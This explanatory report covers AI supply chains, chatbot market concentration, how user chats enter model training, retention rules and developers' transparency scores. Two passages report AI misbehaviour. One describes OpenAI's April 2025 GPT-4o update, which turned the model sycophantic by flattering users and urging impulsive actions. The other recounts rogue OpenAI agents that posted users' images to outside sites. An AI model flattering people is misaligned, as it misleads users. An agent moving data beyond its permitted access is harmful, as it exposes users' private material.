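| Route planner | Estimates travel times | Rarely anywhere | No, for single requests |
| Social media feed | Ranks posts | "Suggested" labels, settings | No, but separate EU rules require platforms to explain their main ranking criteria |
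| Search summary | Writes an answer from web pages | A label above the text | Probably, because it generates new text |
| Voice assistant | Interprets speech and replies | Brand name, spoken notice | Yes |
| A shop's help chat | Answers customers' questions | A notice at the start | Yes, unless staff properly review and send the replies |
| Summary button in an email app | Condenses a long thread | Sparkle icon, settings | Unclear |

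It is unclear whether pressing a summary button counts as interaction. The Commission counts a single prompt with a single reply as interaction but excludes some systems whose output the user only sees, and pressing a button falls somewhere between the two.

A European who used these notices to list the AI in a phone would produce roughly the list that most Americans seem to have had in mind when they answered Gallup. This is partly deliberate, because the duty exists mainly to prevent deception, and people don't mistake a spam filter for a human being. If every filter and ranking had its own banner, people would soon ignore them all, and the Commission warns companies about this "banner blindness".

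Where a notice does appear, users learn only that a reply came from a machine. The European Commission hopes this will help people avoid relying too much on AI and "calibrate their trust", but they still do not know how often the machine is right. The notice also need not include what happens to the conversation afterwards or whose model wrote the reply. The duty to provide it falls on the company that puts the service on the market under its own name, and a company that only supplies the model is outside Article 50. This gives users an obvious place to complain, but it also means that the supplier can remain undisclosed.

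### Following a summary button to its suppliers

Suppose a small company makes an email app with a button marked "Summarise". When a user presses it, the app sends the email thread to the company's servers, where software adds an instruction, perhaps to summarise the thread in three sentences. The company has no language model of its own, so the software sends the thread and the instruction to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The provider runs its model in data centres that it often rents from a cloud company, usually Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A company such as Nvidia designs the chips in those data centres, and TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan. The model provider returns the summary to the email company's servers, which send it to the user's app.

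The small company rents a model because renting is cheap. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Summarising a 3,000-token thread in 100 tokens therefore costs about $0.00035, or 35 cents per thousand summaries. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, a thousand summaries would cost $3.50. An app maker that finds a better price can switch models overnight without changing the button users see.

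The text of the emails passes through the computers of the app maker, the model provider and the cloud company. The chip designer sells hardware and normally doesn't receive the text. The contracts between these companies determine who may keep the text and for how long, and the user is not a party to most of them. Errors are just as hard to trace. If the summary leaves out a deadline, the fault may lie in the model's output, or the app may have cut off the end of a long thread before sending it to the model.

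In Gmail, by contrast, Google makes the app and the model, runs the data centres and designs many of the chips. Users have only one name to remember and one privacy policy to read, but they have even less information for working out which part of Google does what.

European data protection law helps users a little in identifying the companies in between. A privacy notice has to list the recipients of personal data "or categories of recipients", so an app maker can write "AI service providers" without naming them. However, in a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people who request access to their data are generally entitled to the recipients' names.

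Seeing some of the company names can mislead people. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, interviewed 21 people in the United States about booking a hotel through a chatbot. Each participant tried it with Google's Gemini, which used Google's own hotel service, and with ChatGPT, which used the travel company Expedia, then drew a diagram of where they thought their information went. Twenty had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had any about ChatGPT. Earlier privacy research had generally found the opposite, that people were more at ease when a single company handled everything.

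The diagrams suggest that the ChatGPT chain seemed safer partly because participants left out OpenAI, the company that received their information first. All 21 drew the same kind of diagram for ChatGPT, with information passing from the user to ChatGPT and on to Expedia. They had noticed Expedia's icon on the screen, and many already knew the company. For Gemini, participants drew four different kinds of diagram, and in most of them Google received the data. Wang and colleagues consider all four kinds incomplete or inaccurate.

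With 21 people and one task, the study is too small to show that users in general trust a chain of companies more than a single one. The two bookings also differed. ChatGPT could not complete a reservation at the time and sent people to Expedia's site to finish, while the Gemini version ended with a screenshot of a confirmed booking. Some participants may have worried less about ChatGPT because they believed they had given it less information. Google's reputation for collecting data may also have mattered. Still, the results are a reason for caution about a popular remedy, more visible cues like the Expedia icon, which Wang and colleagues recommend. Such cues are accurate, but a user who sees one company's logo may stop looking for the others.

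### How concentrated the market is

Many different apps can lead back to the same few suppliers. A standard way to measure this is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of each company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal companies score 100. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so one company with 60 percent of a market adds 3,600 points, while six with 10 percent each add a total of 600. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

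Momentic, a marketing agency, publishes each chatbot's share of visits to the seven largest chatbot websites, using estimates from the analytics company Similarweb. In October 2026, ChatGPT had 56.6 percent of these visits, Google's Gemini had 24.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude had 11.7 percent. The other four were far smaller, with 3.5 percent for DeepSeek, 1.9 for Grok, 0.8 for Perplexity and 0.7 for Microsoft's Copilot. The sum of the squared shares, a standard measure of market concentration, is 3,968, about the same as in a market with two and a half companies of equal size. The table shows that the result depends heavily on what one counts. Its last two rows use figures from Statcounter (2026), which counts how often people click through from a chatbot to another website, and from Fortune (2026), which reports shares of the app market.

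| What the shares measure | ChatGPT's share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Web visits worldwide, October 2025 | 73.1% | 5,577 |
| Web visits worldwide, April 2026 | 54.7% | 3,839 |
| Web visits worldwide, October 2026 | 56.6% | 3,968 |
| Web visits in the US, October 2026 | 62.9% | 4,458 |
| Clicks to other websites, March 2026 | 78.2% | 6,252 |
| Mobile apps, early 2026 | 45.3% | At least 2,687 |

The app figure is a minimum because it counts only ChatGPT and Gemini. The click figure favours chatbots that provide many links. The web figures leave out big Chinese services such as Doubao and assistants built into other products, such as Meta AI in Meta's apps. They also miss most use of Copilot, which happens inside Windows and Office. Including all of these would lower the index, but to bring it below 1,800 they would have to make up about a third of the enlarged total and each have a tiny share.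 None of these measures includes the summary button, whose maker reaches the model without visiting any chatbot's website.

Further down the supply chain, cloud computing is less concentrated than chatbots but still has only a few big suppliers. Synergy Research Group put Amazon's share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at 29 percent in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's at 20 and Google's at 13. Those three shares contribute 1,410 points to the index, and smaller companies would add little. National markets can be more concentrated. In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of British spending on these services, and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched supplier in a year.

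Chip makers are harder to compare because Google and Amazon design some chips for their own data centres, and those do not show up as ordinary sales. Among companies that mainly sell chips to others, Nvidia is far ahead, with reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter ending in October 2025. AMD reported $4.3 billion, including sales of ordinary server processors, for the quarter ending a month earlier.

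The companies at different levels also have stakes in one another. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received rights to a share of revenue and, in some cases, to consultation and control. The AI developers had agreed to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud suppliers and give the investors sensitive information that competitors lacked. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Some terms have since changed. In October 2025, for example, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

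The companies can reasonably reply that monopolists do not usually lose customers this fast. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) describes "a genuinely competitive three-way field", in which ChatGPT's share of web visits fell from about 76 percent to 53 percent in the year to May 2026. Momentic's figures show that visits to Claude were more than six times as high in October 2026 as a year earlier, while the index for web visits fell by 29 percent. Momentic also reports that list prices kept falling that autumn. App makers can now choose between several good models, which was much less true in 2023.

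This is strong evidence that ChatGPT's early lead did not lock its users in, whatever advantage their data may have given it. It is weaker evidence that the market will keep getting more competitive. The index has risen slowly since April, and even at its lowest it was more than twice the American threshold. Gemini took most of the share that ChatGPT lost, and Similarweb attributes its rise to Google's existing distribution through Search, Android and its office software. The index also counts Gemini and Claude as unrelated competitors, although Google is an investor in Anthropic. App makers can avoid all of these companies by using open-weight models, but they still need someone to supply the computers.

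Competition helps users most on things they can compare, such as price, speed and how good the replies seem. Users cannot compare how providers actually handle deleted conversations, so a provider gains few customers by handling these conversations better. One advantage of concentration is that outside inspectors would have few systems to inspect. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together account for 93 percent of the web visits that Momentic counts.

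## Following usage data into training

A person who pastes a medical letter into a chatbot sends the provider a copy, which the provider may use to train the next model. Usage data is everything a service records from its users, including prompts, uploads, clicks, ratings and corrections. Providers' policies and help pages partly describe how this data gets into training.

### From a pasted letter to a changed model

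The provider first logs the letter, the question and the reply, partly so that the user can find the chat again. OpenAI keeps this content on its own computers and on those of its contractors, in the United States and elsewhere.

The provider then separates the chats it may train on from those it may not. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user has opted out, but by default does not train on data from business accounts or its programming interface. So OpenAI normally does not train on an email thread that a small company's "Summarise" button sends through the programming interface, but it may train on the same thread if the owner of the emails pastes it into ChatGPT using a personal account.

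If a user who has opted out of training taps thumbs-down on a poor explanation of the medical letter, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, including the letter.

The next step is to filter the data. OpenAI reduces the amount of personal information in its training data but gives few details of how. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared six large American developers and found that only Microsoft described removing specific items from chats, such as names, phone numbers and addresses. Microsoft also blurs faces in images. Such filters work best on details with a recognisable form, so a letter about the only vet on a small island still identifies the vet after the name is removed.

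People read some of the chats too. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors see them to investigate abuse, help a customer, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It also sends selected portions to outside companies, where workers label or rate the text. Google warns users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contractors reviewing chats for Meta. The contractors routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

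The developer selects what to train on from the data that remains. OpenAI's help pages give no criteria for this selection. A developer with a billion users can be selective. The millionth request for a birthday poem is probably of little use for training, while a conversation in which the user had to correct the chatbot three times might expose a weakness. Users cannot find out whether the developer selected their conversations.

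Training has two main stages, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. In the first, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal answers, written by people or by existing models. A real chat can supply the question for such an example even if the developer discards the original answer. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and the training program scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", which may measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

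Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their ratings and habits with those of people on the old one. Usage data can therefore influence both a model's training and the decision to release it.

Switching training off does not remove a user's earlier chats from training runs that have already started or from finished models, as Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains for Claude. The owner of a simple spam filter could subtract one email from its word counts and get exactly the filter that would have existed without it, but nobody has an equally simple way to remove one conversation's effect from billions of weights.

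### How a preference becomes a score

Chatbots sometimes show two answers and ask which is better. To train on the replies, a developer has to turn them into numbers. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each answer a score, s, and makes the chance of choosing answer A over answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

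P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent. Turning the formula round gives the difference in scores that fits the choices people made:

s_A − s_B = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

If answer A flatters the user, answer B is candid, and raters pick A 60 percent of the time, A's score is higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. If they picked A 90 percent of the time, the difference would be about 2.20. Developers generally use scores like these to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts scores for unrated answers.

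Training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. A common recipe rewards the chatbot for high scores and penalises it for moving too far from the model it started as. If the recipe works perfectly, the result is:

new odds of A over B = old odds of A over B × e^((s_A − s_B) ÷ β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. If a chatbot was initially equally likely to write either answer, then with β at 1 it would now write the flattering one 60 percent of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred it. With β at 0.1, it would write the flattering one 98 percent of the time (odds of about 58 to 1), even though four in ten raters preferred the candid one.

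A thumbs-up rates one answer instead of comparing two, so the developer needs a slightly different calculation, such as predicting the chance that an answer will get a thumbs-up. As with comparisons, if people reward flattery, flattering answers will score higher. The score also reflects only the opinions of people who press the button.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

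OpenAI first explained, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave a fuller account on 2 May. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including better use of feedback and memory and fresher data. One of the changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse.

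Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering one ahead by 0.41. If the ratings carry 20 percent of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.32. If they carry 60 percent, the flattering answer wins by about 0.05, although no rater has changed their mind. (The weights are invented, because OpenAI's account does not include the real ones.)

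The checks before release also failed. The results of OpenAI's automated tests were generally good, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. Users' approval had helped to shape the model, and OpenAI then treated their approval as evidence that the model was good, so the A/B test was unlikely to catch a fault that users enjoyed.

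*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Lowe understood this to be the first time OpenAI had added a reward based on such data. But in its first explanation, the company described thumbs ratings as part of how it taught its models, so they may not have been entirely new. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and outsiders cannot rerun the training with the ratings left out to see what difference they made.

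### What developers gain from real conversations

The GPT-4o episode justifies caution about ratings, but it is a weak reason to stop learning from users. The best published evidence that real use helps comes from an older paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI. They collected prompts that customers had submitted and added some that contractors had written. About 40 contractors then wrote and ranked answers. After training on these, a model with 1.3 billion weights produced answers that people preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

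That experiment shows the value of real questions and of careful ratings by contractors who had instructions and training. People who tap a thumbs-up in an app have neither, so the experiment does not show that their casual ratings are worth much.

Companies also cite safety as a reason to collect chats. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), shared chats make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. This is plausible, since a developer's staff will not think of every innocent reason to ask about poisons. Microsoft argues that varied conversations help its models with regional languages and cultural references. Both companies want the data, so their word alone is weak evidence, but real use does reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI, for example, discovered partly through user feedback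 that the April update had gone wrong.

A developer could get these benefits without using people's chats by default. It could ask for volunteers or pay participants instead, though it would probably get fewer and less varied conversations.

### What the policies of six developers allow

King and colleagues at Stanford University examined the rules for this collection at Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started from each company's main privacy policy in May 2025 and followed its links to further policies and help pages. They also opened an account with each chatbot to find documents that appeared only there, which brought the total to 28. They coded the documents by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's coding.

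King and colleagues' main finding is that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. In May 2025 Anthropic still used chats only with the user's explicit agreement, but they counted it because it announced a change before they published. Amazon's privacy policies did not mention AI training, so they relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot, which told users that Amazon might keep their content to improve its services, "including AI models". Their own summary table, however, marks Amazon as "Not Specified".

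They also report that four of the six appear to train on children's chats. Microsoft ruled this out for signed-in users under 18, and Anthropic did not accept users under 18, though it did not check their ages. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if the teenagers opted in. The researchers inferred the practice at Amazon, Meta and OpenAI because these companies allowed users aged 13 and over and mentioned no separate treatment for teenagers. The inference is weakest for Amazon, since the paper's table lists it as not allowing accounts for that age group. It looks sound for OpenAI, whose help page now explains that a parent can control whether a linked teenager's chats are used for training.

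Policies are also an imperfect guide to what companies do. A company that says it "may" train on uploaded photos has reserved the right to do so but may not have exercised it. King and colleagues generally treat such wording as a description of practice. That assumption is sensible for somebody deciding what to type, but it doesn't show how much of the material ends up in a model.

The default has changed little since the study. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported in September 2026 that most major chatbots still used consumers' conversations for training by default. Providers generally do not train on business customers' conversations by default, and King and colleagues describe this difference as a two-tier system of privacy.

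Users care about how companies obtain and handle this data. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American users of ChatGPT. Eighty-two percent considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47 percent had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35 percent their finances. Each participant also judged 30 short scenarios in which their chats were shared. Consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details made sharing more acceptable. The survey detected no effect from who received the chats or why, even though the recipients ranged from a hospital to a big technology company. People's answers to imaginary scenarios may differ from what they would accept in practice.

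### Anthropic's change of terms

Consent was in dispute when Anthropic changed its terms on 28 August 2025. Until then, it had trained on consumers' chats only if they explicitly agreed or reported a conversation. The new terms covered the free and paid personal versions of Claude, including its coding tool, Claude Code, but not business customers. They applied only to new chats and old ones that the user resumed. Existing users initially had until 28 September to decide, but Anthropic extended the deadline to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

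Anthropic presented this as "giving users the choice to allow their data to be used". Its later help page, *Is my data used for model training?*, lists the setting as one reason for using chats for training, then adds "otherwise explicitly opting in", for example by joining a testing programme. The word "otherwise" implies that leaving the setting on also counts as opting in.

Outsiders described the change differently. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic could now use the data unless the user disabled the setting. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes the pop-up that existing users saw, which had a large black "Accept" button and a much smaller switch for training, already turned on. A dark pattern is a design that steers people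 into a choice they might not otherwise make.

A switch that starts in the "on" position is ordinarily called an opt-out. Users had to notice the switch and turn it off to refuse training, so anyone who pressed "Accept" without reading had agreed to it. Anthropic did put the question to every existing user, which is better than quietly editing a policy. But if it had wanted only people who actively agreed, it could have left the switch off or offered two equal buttons. The terms confuse even specialists, and a footnote in the Stanford study wrongly describes Anthropic's change as a move from opt-out to opt-in.

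Wheeler also reports that the revised policy justifies some uses of data by Anthropic's "legitimate interest" in making sure that AI benefits society. Under European data protection law, a company that relies on legitimate interest does not need the user's consent, but it has to weigh its own interest against the user's rights.

### How long the conversations stay

Anthropic's change also affected how long it stores chats. The company now keeps them for five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days, as before, if the user refuses. The choice about training therefore also determines how long hackers could steal a copy or a court could demand one.

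Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, collected the retention rules of several providers and found long exceptions in most of them. The table combines their findings, those of King and colleagues, and information from the companies' own pages. The entries for Google, Amazon and Meta date from 2025.

| Provider | Ordinary chats | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No fixed limit while they stay in the user's history; deleted chats go within 30 days | Chats it has already separated from the account, or must keep for security or legal reasons |
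| Anthropic | Five years with training allowed, 30 days without | Five years for feedback; up to two years for chats flagged by safety filters, and seven for the filters' scores |
| Google | 18 months, or 3 or 36 if the user prefers | Three years for chats that a person has reviewed, even after the user deletes them |
| Amazon and Meta | No fixed limit | None needed |

Mireshghallah and Li say that Anthropic keeps feedback for ten years, while the company's August 2025 announcement gives five. They also describe a May 2025 court order, in a lawsuit brought by the New York Times, that made OpenAI preserve chats users had deleted. ChatGPT users were not parties to the case. In autumn 2025, the court ended the general duty to save newly deleted chats.

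An incident in 2026 revealed a less expected risk of keeping copies for training. On 25 September, Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had sent data from internal training and testing systems to outside websites. In 53 instances, the agents had posted images to image-hosting sites under unlisted links. All the images came from users who had put them into ChatGPT and had not opted out of training. OpenAI had got most of them taken down and was still trying to remove the rest. It declined to say whether the images were AI-generated or identified real people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*.

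Fifty-three is a tiny number for a service of ChatGPT's size. How the agents reached the images matters more than the number, because most discussion of training and privacy is about models that memorise text and later repeat it. Here the agents had access to the images themselves, in a system that most users would not have imagined when they left the training setting on.

### Whether usage data keeps rivals out

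If usage data makes models better, the company with the most users might stay ahead permanently. Economists call this a data network effect, a more careful version of the loop that eWEEK described. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish two ways a product can improve using customer data. Across-user learning uses one customer's data to improve the product for everybody, as when ratings change ChatGPT's weights, while within-user learning improves it only for that customer, as when a chatbot stores the fact that a user is vegetarian.

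Across-user learning helps the largest provider attract new customers. Within-user learning makes existing customers reluctant to leave, since a rival's chatbot would have to start from nothing, and even a small provider can benefit from it. In an earlier Harvard Business Review article, *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020), Hagiu and Wright argue that the advantage lasts only if, among other conditions, the data stays valuable as more of it arrives and rivals cannot buy it or copy the improvements.

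Web search is the strongest example. In August 2024 a US federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and that the data from them improved its results, especially for unusual queries. In September 2025 he ordered Google to share some of the data with qualified competitors.

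Chatbots depend less on their users than search engines do. Much of what a language model knows comes from public web pages and other text that a newcomer can also collect or license. The value of additional ratings also falls quickly. If 60 percent of all users prefer one style of answer, the typical error in estimating that figure from n ratings is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ n)

With 100 ratings the error is about 4.9 percentage points, with 10,000 it is 0.49, and with a million it is 0.05. The last 990,000 ratings reduce the error by less than half a point. They would not have prevented the GPT-4o problem either, because a million ratings from people who like flattery only measure that preference more precisely. Ouyang and colleagues needed only about 13,000 prompts for their first stage of fine-tuning and about 33,000 for their reward model. A company with very few users could get that many by paying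 people.

Having more conversations to learn from still helps with rare requests. If one conversation in a million concerns a particular combination of medicines, a service with 100 million conversations has a hundred examples, and a service with one million has one. Google had the same advantage with unusual queries.

Developers can fill some of these gaps with synthetic data, which is training material that a model generates. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes growing use of it, particularly where real data is scarce. A newcomer can do the same, but OpenAI may use existing information as well as its models to produce synthetic prompts, so these may still depend on what users have typed. In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without people's ratings because a computer can check the answer. DeepSeek trained the reasoning of its R1 model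 largely this way. In January 2025, R1 came close to OpenAI's best released model on several tests, although DeepSeek had far fewer users.

Anthropic is an even better counterexample. Well before September 2025, it was among the leading developers even though its rivals trained on consumers' chats by default and it did not. It had human data from feedback, volunteers and paid contractors, but it clearly did not need a stock of conversations as large as ChatGPT's to compete. Both newcomers did need expensive computing, and Anthropic got much of its money from Amazon and Google. On this evidence, a lack of capital is a higher barrier than a lack of users.

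Anthropic said it changed its terms because the data would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning. The argument for a data network effect may be getting stronger in coding. A session with a coding agent can record what the user wanted, every step the agent took, the errors that followed and whether the program finally ran, while a thumbs-up records only that the user was pleased. Anthropic's new terms include such sessions, and OpenAI has a separate setting for training on the full environments in which its coding agent, Codex, works. These records are harder than thumbs-up ratings to replace with a few thousand paid ratings, but the companies that hold them have not published how much the records improve a model.

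## Reading what providers disclose

Nearly everything outsiders know about how chats get into training comes from documents the providers wrote. Apart from the privacy policy, the main ones are the usage policy and two documents that providers write mostly for specialists, the model card (or system card) and the summary of training data.

### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a developer's report on one model. A system card also covers the filters and other software around the model, though companies use the two names loosely. Either should cover what the developer tested, how the model scored and what safeguards the developer added. The usual readers are researchers, regulators, journalists and companies choosing a model for their own products.

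Readers can first check the model's exact name, because the app may have since moved to another model. They can then check what the developer tested for, because good results are reassuring only about the faults somebody looked for. OpenAI learned this when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users.

Whether outsiders can repeat the tests also matters. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what 13 developers disclosed about their main models. Twelve published tests of what the model could do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None reported how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Without that figure, a high score may mean either that the model can solve the problems or that it had been trained on them. Only four of the 13 both tested for risks before release and published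 the results at release.

Even a full set of results may not help an ordinary reader. IBM reported a score of 0.81 for "PII leakage" (leaks of personally identifiable information), on a scale where higher is better. Another developer could compare its own model with that score, but someone deciding whether to paste in a medical letter cannot tell from it how likely the letter is to leak.

Cards tend to give little detail about training data. OpenAI's card for its o3 and o4-mini models, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, lists public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The last category combines customers' chats with the work of paid trainers, so a reader cannot tell how much data came from either.

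Some cards also come late. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one, and critics said this broke a promise it had made at the White House in 2023, as Fortune (2025) reported. Google called the accusation "inaccurate". It then published a six-page card, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called "meager documentation", according to Fortune.

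### The summary of training data

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data on a standard form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is seven pages long. The form is mainly for people who may have rights over the data, such as authors and publishers, but it also has a section on users.

OpenAI gives most of the quantities in very wide bands. It used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, more than a million hours of audio and between 10,000 and a million hours of video. It names one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. It also collected pages with its own crawler, GPTBot, between about 2018 and August 2025. The form has a box for the most relevant domain names, where the European Commission asks large companies to list the top 10 percent by amount of content. OpenAI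 filled the box with kinds of site, including patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", so a local newspaper cannot tell from this answer whether OpenAI copied its articles.

The section on users has two boxes. OpenAI ticked "No" for training on people's interactions with the model itself and "Yes" for training on interactions with its other products and services, such as ChatGPT and Codex. The answers probably differ because GPT-5.2 did not exist while OpenAI was gathering the data, so the conversations were with earlier models. The second answer is the one that matters to ChatGPT users, but it is easy to stop reading after the first. OpenAI does not say how many conversations it used or how it chose them.

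OpenAI dated the summary 30 July 2026, more than seven months after it put GPT-5.2 on the European market and three days before the EU could start fining companies for breaking this part of the Act.

### Usage policies

A usage policy lists what customers may and may not do with a service. Users can learn from it what might get an account closed. The policy is for the people and businesses who use the product and for the provider's lawyers, who may need to show that the company had forbidden something. All 13 companies that Wan and colleagues examined publish their permitted and prohibited uses.

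Companies often leave out how they enforce their rules, which matters for privacy because enforcement can involve reading chats. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described human reviewers and automated systems, with warnings, suspensions and bans for repeat offenders. Wan and colleagues describe the card for o3 as much sparser, and quote only a remark that the model can refuse to create an image if a prompt may violate the policies. OpenAI may well have kept the same reviewers and stopped describing them. A rule against a use is also no evidence that the model will refuse to help with it.

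### How 13 companies scored

Wan and colleagues' paper is the third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities began in 2023. "Foundation model" is their term for a large model that companies adapt to many uses. A company earns one point for each of the Index's 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, agreed 89.4 percent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then dispute their scores. The Index measures disclosure, not good conduct, so a company could gain points for disclosing that it sells every chat.

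The mean score in 2025 was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM's 95 was the highest in any edition. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14 each. The table also shows points for two groups of indicators, one on how companies acquired their training data and one on how people use the finished models.

| Company | Total (of 100) | Change since 2024 | Acquiring training data (of 12) | Use of the model (of 5) |
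|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | 12 | 4 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | 7 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | −9 | 11 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | 3 | 3 |
| Google | 41 | −6 | 4 | 0 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | 4 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | 2 | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | 0 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | New | 0 | 0 |

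(The paper also gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but only 46 and 31 fit the mean it reports.)

Stanford HAI, the university institute behind the Index, announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The headline is fair for several companies, but the 17-point fall in the mean exaggerates the decline. The nine companies in both editions fell by about 6 points on average. Most of the remaining difference comes from changes in which companies were included, because the four newcomers average 21.5 and the top scorer of 2024, with 85, was no longer in the Index.

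The indicators also changed. Of the 100 used in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were reworked versions of old ones, and only nine stayed the same. The researchers deliberately made some of them harder to satisfy, so part of the fall in scores reflects stricter criteria. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

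Some of the decline in disclosure is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024, at 1.2 trillion tokens, but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found that seven of the 23 companies approached in 2025, or 30 percent, agreed to prepare a report, down from 74 percent the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not regard itself as an AI developer.

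Two indicators concern training on usage data. A company earns the first by naming the five products that supply the most usage data, and the second by describing how it tells users of those products that their data is used for training. OpenAI earned neither, and its entry for both is "Not disclosed". The first point was not hard to earn, since the sample answer in the scoring guide is a single sentence naming a chatbot and a social media platform. IBM must have earned both points, since it got all 12 in the group that includes these indicators, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI got none in that group. Google described a link to a privacy page in the settings of its Gemini app, and the scorers noted in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* that this gave information about how Google notifies users.

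The five indicators in the table's last column concern how much people use a model, what for, in which countries, and how long the company keeps their data. Companies earned 25 percent of these points on average. A company generally gets credit on the Index if it admits what it doesn't know and says who does, so Writer's perfect score does not mean that it published usage figures. Writer and IBM sell to businesses, and explained that they lacked information from those customers. Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. They also found that Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, among others, did not explain in their privacy policies whether deleting a user's data also removes it from the training data.

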